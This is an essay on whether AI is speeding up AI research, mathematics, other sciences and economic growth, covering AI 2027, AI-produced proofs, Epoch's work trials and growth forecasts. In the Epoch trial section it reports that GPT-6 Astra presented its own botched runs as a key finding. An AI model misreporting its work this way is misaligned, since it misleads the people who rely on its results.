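Kaplan's finding supports believers in the loop in one respect. Anthropic kept finding good algorithms while its training runs stayed comparatively small, which weakens the suspicion that such algorithms turn up only as runs get bigger. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, concluded that AI could speed up progress further even without much larger training runs, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports.

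However, the figure of 10^26 covers the training of a finished model and leaves out failed experiments. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### "AI 2027" so far

The best-known forecast of a rapid loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. In the scenario, AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year, so the most important predictions cannot be checked yet.

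When the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their new model of December 2025 predicted full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had, but in 2026 they moved their dates earlier as evidence of acceleration grew. By December 2026, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought it plausible that the base models of the time were already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with other kinds of further training, even if pretraining stopped improving.

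Mowshowitz considers METR's twofold speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithms. If algorithms had supplied half of earlier progress, as *AI 2027* assumed, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. If algorithms had supplied 80%, about 2.1 times would be enough. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3 during 2026, so Anthropic was on schedule or a little ahead in October if AI caused nearly all of the acceleration, though METR credits AI with only most of it.

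The scenario was inaccurate in other respects. In it, OpenBrain trains its public model of late 2025 with 10^27 operations, at least ten times as many as most of the Claude models a year later. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted, and that the gap was widening.

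Whether *AI 2027* is ahead or behind therefore depends on the kind of task. Mowshowitz relies on tests with clear answers, while Naam relies on ordinary research work, where goals change and people disagree about whether a job was done well. For the scenario to hold, AI must master that kind of work within about a year.

### How strong is the loop?

Naam had already estimated in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He based this on a model of the loop and on evidence that it weakens at every stage. Large gains in AI capability produce much smaller gains in research. Research gets harder over time, so keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He also saw no sign of acceleration.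 He acknowledged that he could be wrong, because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

The November figures made one part of this argument out of date within weeks, because OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's scores had both been improving faster. Their effect on the estimate is easiest to see in a simple model. Let s be the strength of the loop, so that every 1% of progress from outside it, through people and new chips, leads to a further s% through better AI, which leads to another s²%, and so on. The total is 1 + s + s² + …, which equals 1/(1 − s) when s is below 1. At s = 1 the sum has no limit and the loop sustains itself.

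| Basis of the estimate | Strength s | Progress compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, September 2026 | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.25 times as fast |
| METR, if AI caused half of the speed-up | 0.31 | 1.45 times |
| METR, if AI caused all of it | 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.5 times |

The last row uses the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each point on the index adds about 9% to research effort, where 15% is needed. By METR's figures, the loop at Anthropic would have to become about two to three times stronger to sustain itself, instead of five to ten times. This revision is substantial, but it assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and that the effects have had time to appear in full. The loop at OpenAI may be closer to Naam's estimate, since Pachocki gave automation the smaller part of the credit there.

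A strength of 0.47 would be remarkable but too weak for an explosion. If s stayed at that level, AI would keep improving at about twice the old pace, but only as long as people and new chips kept up their share. For the loop to sustain itself, s has to rise, which requires AI to take over more of the research that people still do. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times as more data came in. The slow growth that Naam found on real research tasks is the best evidence so far that the rise will take longer than benchmark scores imply.

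## Mathematics in 2026, a field that sped up

By the autumn of 2026, AI was already doing much of the research in mathematics itself. Its contributions had been modest in spring 2025, when Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of the results with a few months' work. Between September and December 2026, AI settled five questions that had been open for 47 to 167 years.

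### Five results in 87 days

| Date (2026) | Problem | Result | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | The equations for a moving fluid can break down in finite time, even from a smooth start. | about 90 |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | All the zeros of a certain function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. | 167 |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, and no method can do better. | 57 |
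| 24 November | Strongly polynomial linear programming | An efficient method can find the best plan under linear constraints in a number of steps that does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. | 47 |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | The conjecture is false, because some spaces match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. | 70 |

The last three ages depend on which year one counts from. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that the school method of multiplying matrices is not the fastest. Leonid Khachiyan found an efficient method for linear programming in 1979, but it takes more steps when the input numbers have more digits. John Milnor discovered the first "exotic" spheres, in seven dimensions, in 1956.

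OpenAI's models produced four of the five results. Andreas Maier describes one in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Sophie Huiberts another in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and GeekRadar the latest in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. None of them will necessarily change industry soon. In matrix multiplication, for example, n^2.25 is a billion for matrices with 10,000 rows, while the school method's n^3 is a trillion. But n^2.25 leaves out a constant factor, which could make the new method slower for every matrix people use.

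The first result concerns a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations can develop one in finite time. A real fluid consists of molecules and cannot follow the equations to that point, just as no real population could follow von Foerster's curve. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The effort began a week before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) adds that the result raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so the proof may have relied on work done before that week.

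The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a well-documented failure. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts that a staff member asked Claude in August to attempt a proof. Claude did not succeed, but it raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. That was a fair reading of the result, since even a share of 100% could leave a few exceptions, but it gave no indication of how soon a proof would come. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began serious work with Claude on 6 October, and they had a proof by mid-November.

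The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and people solved one of them over the next 26 years. AI then solved two in less than eleven weeks. By a crude extrapolation from the earlier pace, two would have taken about half a century.

That pace may not last, because the open problems had accumulated over many generations. A strong enough model can quickly solve all those within its reach, and results may then slow until a better model arrives. OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year before a stronger model began to solve them one after another. Gradual improvement in the models can therefore produce a sudden burst of theorems. Companies also have more reason to announce a proof than a failed attempt, so we cannot infer AI's success rate from the list of successes.

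### What a proof checker changes

Mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof step by step if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. Suppose each AI agent has one chance in a thousand of proving some theorem. If 10,000 agents try independently, about ten should find a correct proof, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. The computer can discard the thousands of wrong proofs automatically, so mathematicians don't have to read them. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so real attempts are not independent, but making many attempts and checking them automatically still helps. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, supply chain or regulator's permission, so once OpenAI had a strong enough model, it could put thousands of agents to work at once.

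Lean took years to become useful. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a long period when only Leonardo de Moura, who started the system, and Sebastian Ullrich were adding code to it. In December 2020, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he thought might be his most important, because he was not entirely sure of the proof. Volunteers finished checking it in July 2022.

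Mathematicians used to rely on human referees alone to check proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Alpöge published his proof on 20 November as 17.4 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independent programs took about 28 minutes and a little over three minutes to check it.

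A checker confirms that each step follows, but someone still has to check that the program proves the right statement and does not assume its conclusion. The reviewers compared the statement with the standard version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

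People cannot read this fast. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand every argument in his own proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, which is still about 1,500 pages at 50 lines per page. Human understanding now lags behind proof in mathematics, but this will delay new theorems only if further research needs people who understand the earlier results.

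### Fermat in 11 days

Translating an existing proof into Lean allows a closer comparison with human effort, because people and machines do much the same job. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that earlier translations needed teams of volunteers. It also suggests that the formal version of a proof in that field would probably be far longer than the original, which would explain why hardly anyone had written one. Less than three months after the post, OpenAI released its result on matrix multiplication with the exponent formalised in Lean.

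In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year funded project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Its first goal was to reduce the proof to results known by the end of the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formalisation. According to its paper *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

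In October the company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, translated a human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days and found errors in it, mostly minor. Georges Gonthier's team took six years, until 2012, to formalise one 255-page part of that proof, the odd order theorem. At that pace, the whole classification would have taken about 350 years.

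The comparison is unfair to Gonthier, whose team had to build most of its tools and libraries first, while AI agents can use what volunteers have since added to Mathlib. It also leaves out the cost of computing. But no plausible correction would bring 350 years close to 24 days. More important for other sciences, the agents started with a proof that people had already found, so they knew what result they had to reach, and a program could reject every wrong step.

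### Where the speed did not carry over

Even within mathematics, the speed-up has been uneven. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank is, roughly, the number of basic solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose to 29 in 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026. Quanta Magazine nevertheless called its November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier, and nobody has settled whether ranks can grow without limit.

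This limit does not always apply. In the same months, Claude made technical advances on the Riemann hypothesis that went beyond Alpöge's expertise. But Alpöge also describes that breakthrough as a new combination of existing methods. Both cases suggest that AI currently works best when most of the necessary tools already exist.

Epoch AI tested models on less tidy tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied Epoch's standards for employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this score does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation,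 because the models may have met the easier requirements. If a person had submitted the same work, they would have had to redo or revise every task.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Lean would have rejected a comparable mistake in a proof, but only a person who understood the experiment could catch this one.

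The second round, in November, included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so having one AI grade another would not make up for the lack of a checker.

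The trend is more favourable to AI. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points from one version to the next. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Eleven tasks at one small research group cannot represent all of science, but they test a kind of judgement that a model does not need in formal mathematics.

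### Sciences that need experiments

AI research is closer to mathematics than most sciences are because its experiments run on computers, though it relies more on experiments than mathematics does. OpenAI hopes for a similar burst of progress in AI research because researchers have often missed simple insights for years. So far, the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is far smaller than the change in mathematics.

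Biology offers a harder test. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that OpenAI had 322 proteins tested in a laboratory. GPT-6.2 had designed their shapes, and 35 of them (11%) attached to their targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program from 2023, had reached about 19% on other targets. The two rates are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that protein design suddenly sped up in 2026. It is new, however, for a general-purpose model to be able to design such proteins at all.

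Anthropic's models have made progress in biology too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports the company's figure that Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of 34 capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies into cells. But Anthropic expects faster laboratory research to depend on AI that can act in the physical world, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On a simulated test of robot control, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

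The proofs of 2026 refute the claim that AI cannot speed up discovery. Forecasters have often skipped the separate question of whether slower fields will speed up too. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI object that predictions of nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without a serious analysis of how hard such things are to build.

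The protein results show how AI might help even where experiments stay slow. At a success rate of 11%, a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs to get one that works. If a better model raised the rate to 50%, the laboratory would need only about two. The saving would be smaller later on, because a protein that attaches to its target would still have to go through trials in patients before it could become a medicine.

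## Forecasts that AI will bring double-digit economic growth

Several people who build AI expect it to make whole economies grow at rates that no rich country has ever sustained, even though much of the economy depends on buildings, machinery, regulators and customers rather than on reasoning alone. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), lists some of the boldest forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

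Some of these claims are less precise than they sound. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean a doubling every year, but his words could also mean two doublings in a decade, which would need growth of only about 15% a year. Amodei has said there is no scientific way to calculate whether growth will be 5, 10 or 15%, according to e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*.

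Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years before forecasting its growth rate, because small differences in the rate compound into very large differences in income.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of the economy after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the current US rate) | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
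| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

Output per person in the United States has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, which amounts to a little over a thirtyfold increase. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 30% a year, total output would grow by a larger factor within 15 years.

### A century of progress in ten years

The most detailed argument for a change on this scale is about technological progress, with economic output following later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of technical progress in less than a decade. They start from the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year, because it depends on training more researchers.

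The AI part grows much faster. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective, for a combined gain of more than tenfold a year. Developers can use such gains to make models cheaper to run as well as more capable. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, for example, fell about 500-fold in under three years. The stock of chips available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If models become ten times cheaper to run and the number of chips grows 2.5-fold, companies can run 25 times as many AI researchers of the same ability.

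While AI does only a tiny share of research, growth in its research effort hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total rises very quickly. If people and AI each contribute one unit this year, next year people contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so total research effort grows thirteenfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power and chips to slow this growth within a decade, but even without a self-improvement loop they project a hundred-billion-fold rise in AI research effort by then. Charles Jones's 1995 equation gives a rough idea of how much effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow 50-fold over a century. To make the same progress in a decade, effort would have to start ten times higher and then grow 50-fold, ending at 500 times today's level. If researchers duplicate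 so much of one another's work that λ is only 0.5, it would have to end at 5,000 times today's level. Even if AI now contributes just a millionth as much as human researchers, a hundred-billion-fold rise would take it to 100,000 times today's human level, which is more than enough.

If the trends continue, a shortage of thinking is therefore unlikely to prevent a century of progress from happening in a decade, but shortages of other things might. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics. They also expect institutions to lag. For example, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the results of its final trials came out, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. They compare living through such a decade to living through the past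 century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Technical progress also has to be turned into factories, houses and services before it raises output. If a century of American growth at the usual 1.7% per person took place in ten years, output per person would rise about 18% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect explosive industrial expansion to follow the explosion in research, but industry can only expand that fast if physical work speeds up too.

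### Why growth theory allows it

In the standard textbook model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, people save part of their output and invest it in machines and buildings. Saving more does not add workers, so as machines become plentiful relative to workers, each new machine adds less to output. Eventually all investment goes to replacing machines that wear out, and output per person can then rise only if technology improves.

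Machines that can replace workers remove this limit. Suppose a country has $3 of capital, meaning machines and buildings, for every $1 of yearly output. It invests a quarter of its output each year, and 5% of its capital wears out. Investment adds 8.3% to the capital stock, so after wear the stock grows by 3.3%. With a fixed workforce, that growth would fade. If the new machines also do the work of new employees, output grows by 3.3% a year too, for as long as people keep investing. If better technology then made the machines three times as productive, investing the same share of output would produce growth of 20% a year.

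This example requires only that machines be productive enough and able to do every kind of work, without an intelligence explosion. If AI also keeps improving technology, growth keeps rising. Moll and Imas doubt that any of this will happen soon, but they stress that standard theory does not limit growth to single digits, and that a slight extension of the model they teach undergraduates can produce an explosion.

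Double-digit growth may not require full automation. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. When growth accelerates depends heavily on how much the remaining tasks slow down the automated ones.

### How far weak links limit output

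Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of weak links to AI in 2017. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises their conclusion that AI that generates ideas could in principle lead to a growth singularity, but that the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds. The economist William Baumol described the underlying problem in the 1960s. As other goods get cheaper, sectors that improve slowly often make up a growing share of the economy.

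Suppose AI makes design free at a firm where 50 people design furniture and 50 assemble it. If the designers sit idle, output doesn't rise, because the firm can't assemble more furniture than before. If they all learn to assemble, output doubles, and it can't rise further until someone speeds up assembly. Likewise, if half of an economy's production becomes free and the other half can be neither sped up nor replaced, output at most doubles. Doubling over 15 years is growth of 4.7% a year.

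The table extends this example to other shares. The growth rates are on top of whatever growth there would have been without AI.

| Share of production that becomes free | Largest possible output (today = 1) | Growth per year if it takes 15 years | Growth per year if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 4.7% | 15% |
| 75% | 4 | 9.7% | 32% |
| 90% | 10 | 16.6% | 58% |

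Weak links therefore limit how far output can rise, but they don't determine how quickly it rises. Even an economy that can only double in size could grow by 15% a year for five years before returning to its old pace. That would satisfy a forecast of double-digit growth without being a runaway process.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) uses similar arithmetic against Amodei. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. The gain would be smaller if people don't want twice as many contracts and bank loans. If they want these in fixed proportion to everything else, output would rise by about 11%, and only if the spare bankers and lawyers find other work. But the calculation assumes that AI will hardly affect construction, hospitality and care, which is doubtful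 if robots improve.

Real weak links are rarely so strict, since people can often substitute one thing for another. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used the past several decades of automation to estimate how easily they do so. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output in their model is about 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4% is less than a third of a percentage point a year. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) points out that under other assumptions in the same paper, growth passes 20% and continues rising toward infinity.

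The choice of assumptions therefore matters more than the equations. Past automation is the best evidence of what happens when part of a job becomes very cheap, and decades of cheaper computing did not make the American economy grow faster. But earlier computers could not take over most of the tasks around the ones they sped up. Someone who expects AI to keep taking over those tasks has little reason to accept an estimate based on earlier computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones himself thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

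### Five conditions and a bet

Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun and will continue. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would also require five other things at the same time.

For AI to bring double-digit growth, automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates rather than shift their money to scarce land and materials, or to services they want from a human being. Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to expect those sales before they invested in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to cause no serious economic damage. And AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technology improved explosively.

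Most models of growth concentrate on production, so it is easy to overlook that the extra output needs buyers. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that few studies address what the higher productivity will be for. A firm that can produce ten times as many reports gains little if nobody wants them. This objection is strong against forecasts that simply multiply today's office work, but weaker against forecasts of new medicines or cheaper houses, which have plenty of unmet demand.

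Moll and Imas are slightly too strict in requiring all five conditions. Even without an explosion in technology, growth could exceed 10% for several years if the economy quickly automated half of its production, and for much longer if productive enough machines could do every kind of work. The conditions also depend on one another, since AI that automated research would probably automate many other jobs. If they were independent, each would need a probability of about 72% for all five to have a 20% chance of holding.

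Moll has accepted odds that imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 in August against $60,000 from MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year before the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes a recovery from a deep recession.

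At these odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the chance of fast growth is above 20%, so MacAskill need not think it likely. He probably needs to put the chance somewhat higher than 20%, because he would win only in a much richer world, where an extra dollar is worth less to him.

Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be very fast. The American economy would be about 50% larger after 15 years of growth at 4.7% than at 2%. Conventional forecasts are much lower. *AI's phony war?*, published by Faster, Please!, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect less than 2% a year over the next decade, and Goldman Sachs just over 2%. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI might add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He assumed that firms could profitably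 automate only a small share of tasks, which looks less safe now than it did then.

Argument has done little to bring the two sides together. Asterisk Magazine describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The forecasters' median was 5% and the experts' was 25%. After both groups read each other's arguments, with rewards for understanding them, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed the same. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the dispute and still did not converge. The magazine attributes this to the arguments being weak compared with the beliefs people bring to them. The economic models support that explanation, because changing one hard-to-measure assumption can turn a forecast of 2% growth into one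 of explosive growth.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes a model that the company's economists presented in September 2026. Users can enter their own assumptions about AI and see the economy they imply. The model treats each job as a collection of tasks. For example, AI could help a nurse write discharge instructions while a person still provided the physical care.

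Anthropic worked out three scenarios for the American economy. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) starts with an economy of about $31 trillion in January 2026, which would reach $33.6 trillion in January 2030 without AI.

| Scenario | Output in 2030 ($ trillion, 2025 prices) | Gain over no AI | Average growth from 2026 to 2030 | Anthropic's headline growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
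| Modest | 34.1 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 36.3 | 8.3% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 44.4 | 32.4% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

Average growth in the extreme scenario is well below the headline rate because growth takes time to accelerate. If the economy grows by only 2% in the first of the four years, it must average 12% in the other three to reach $44.4 trillion.

In the modest scenario described by Financial Express, AI has an economic impact like that of the internet. In the substantial one, it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies don't use it for everything it could do. In the extreme one, AI is more productive than people at most knowledge work, does nearly all of it without supervision, and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and that businesses adopt them very quickly. Jack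 Clark of Anthropic, who presented the $44 trillion figure at the IMF, agreed it sounded far-fetched but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. The figure also depends on businesses changing very quickly, which better technology does not guarantee.

The 32% gain is extraordinary because it would come by 2030, not because of its size. Under the strict weak-link rule, an economy could achieve a gain that large by making about a quarter of production free. Coyle compares the headline rate with China's transformation over a quarter of a century, but China averaged only about 10% a year even in its fastest decades, and it could copy technology that already existed elsewhere.

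Workers as a group would gain almost nothing in this scenario. Their share of output would fall from about 60% to 45.2%. That is about $20 trillion of the $44.4 trillion total, the same amount as 60% of the output expected without AI. Unemployment would reach 12%, and knowledge workers' wages would be more than 10% lower than without AI. The owners of capital would therefore probably have to spend or invest much more for the extra output to be sold.

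Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality* notes that the scenarios leave out economic crises, changes in government policy and robots that could take over manual work. Better robots would make higher growth possible, while a financial crash could push output below even the modest scenario.

AI companies' spending provides some independent evidence for fast growth. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how productive AI would have to become to justify that investment. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the result implies that American output in 2030 will be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher. The brief treats 5 as the most useful benchmark because the higher figures depend on speculative further booms. That benchmark falls between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios. The inference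 works only if the companies' expectations are sound. Railway investors in the 1840s and telecoms investors in the 1990s spent enormous sums on useful technology and lost much of their money.

### Does adoption set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason why growth could be slow even if AI advances rapidly. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend largely on changes in people and organisations. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

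Electricity is the usual precedent. According to AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, electric power was introduced in the 1890s and overtook steam around 1920, but the transition lasted until the 1940s. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A hospital or insurance company that gives its staff an AI assistant may likewise gain little until it changes who decides what and who is responsible for mistakes.

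The best reply is that earlier technologies such as electricity spread slowly because people had to do all the adapting, while sufficiently capable AI would do some of it and so shorten the delay. An AI system that could do a whole job would fit into an organisation much as a new employee does, so the organisation would not need to redesign its work first. Such systems could also help to rewrite old software, train staff and prepare applications to regulators. Even if established companies refused to change, new ones could start with AI doing most of the work and take customers from them.

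This reply is persuasive for software and other services that people buy online, but much less so for hospitals, building sites and courts, where a new firm needs licences, premises and the public's trust. It also assumes AI that can do whole jobs, and in Epoch AI's November trial none of the six models met the standard for employees on any of the tasks. Until AI becomes much more reliable at open-ended work, the speed of adoption will probably determine how quickly it changes most of the economy. After that, electricity will be a less useful precedent.

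### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise measured output when companies spend money on data centres or when people produce more by using it, and these two effects are often confused. Spending on data centres adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend as much next year as this year, it adds nothing to growth, however large the sum. Only the gains from using AI could keep growth higher for decades.

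Spending on AI is large. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, estimated from official tables that AI investment in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $430 billion a year, or 1.6% of output. He attributed 80% of the rise since 2023 in spending on software and computing equipment to AI, then added the cost of data-centre buildings. A rise of that size over three years would add about half a percentage point a year to growth if everything bought were made in the United States.

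Spending on AI data centres can add much less to American output than the amount spent, because statisticians subtract imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. If all that equipment came from Asia, a $100 million data centre would add only about $25 million. Estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 therefore ranged from 92% down to zero, and Goldman Sachs now puts the effect of AI investment at "basically zero". Even the high estimates don't measure whether using AI has made anyone more productive.

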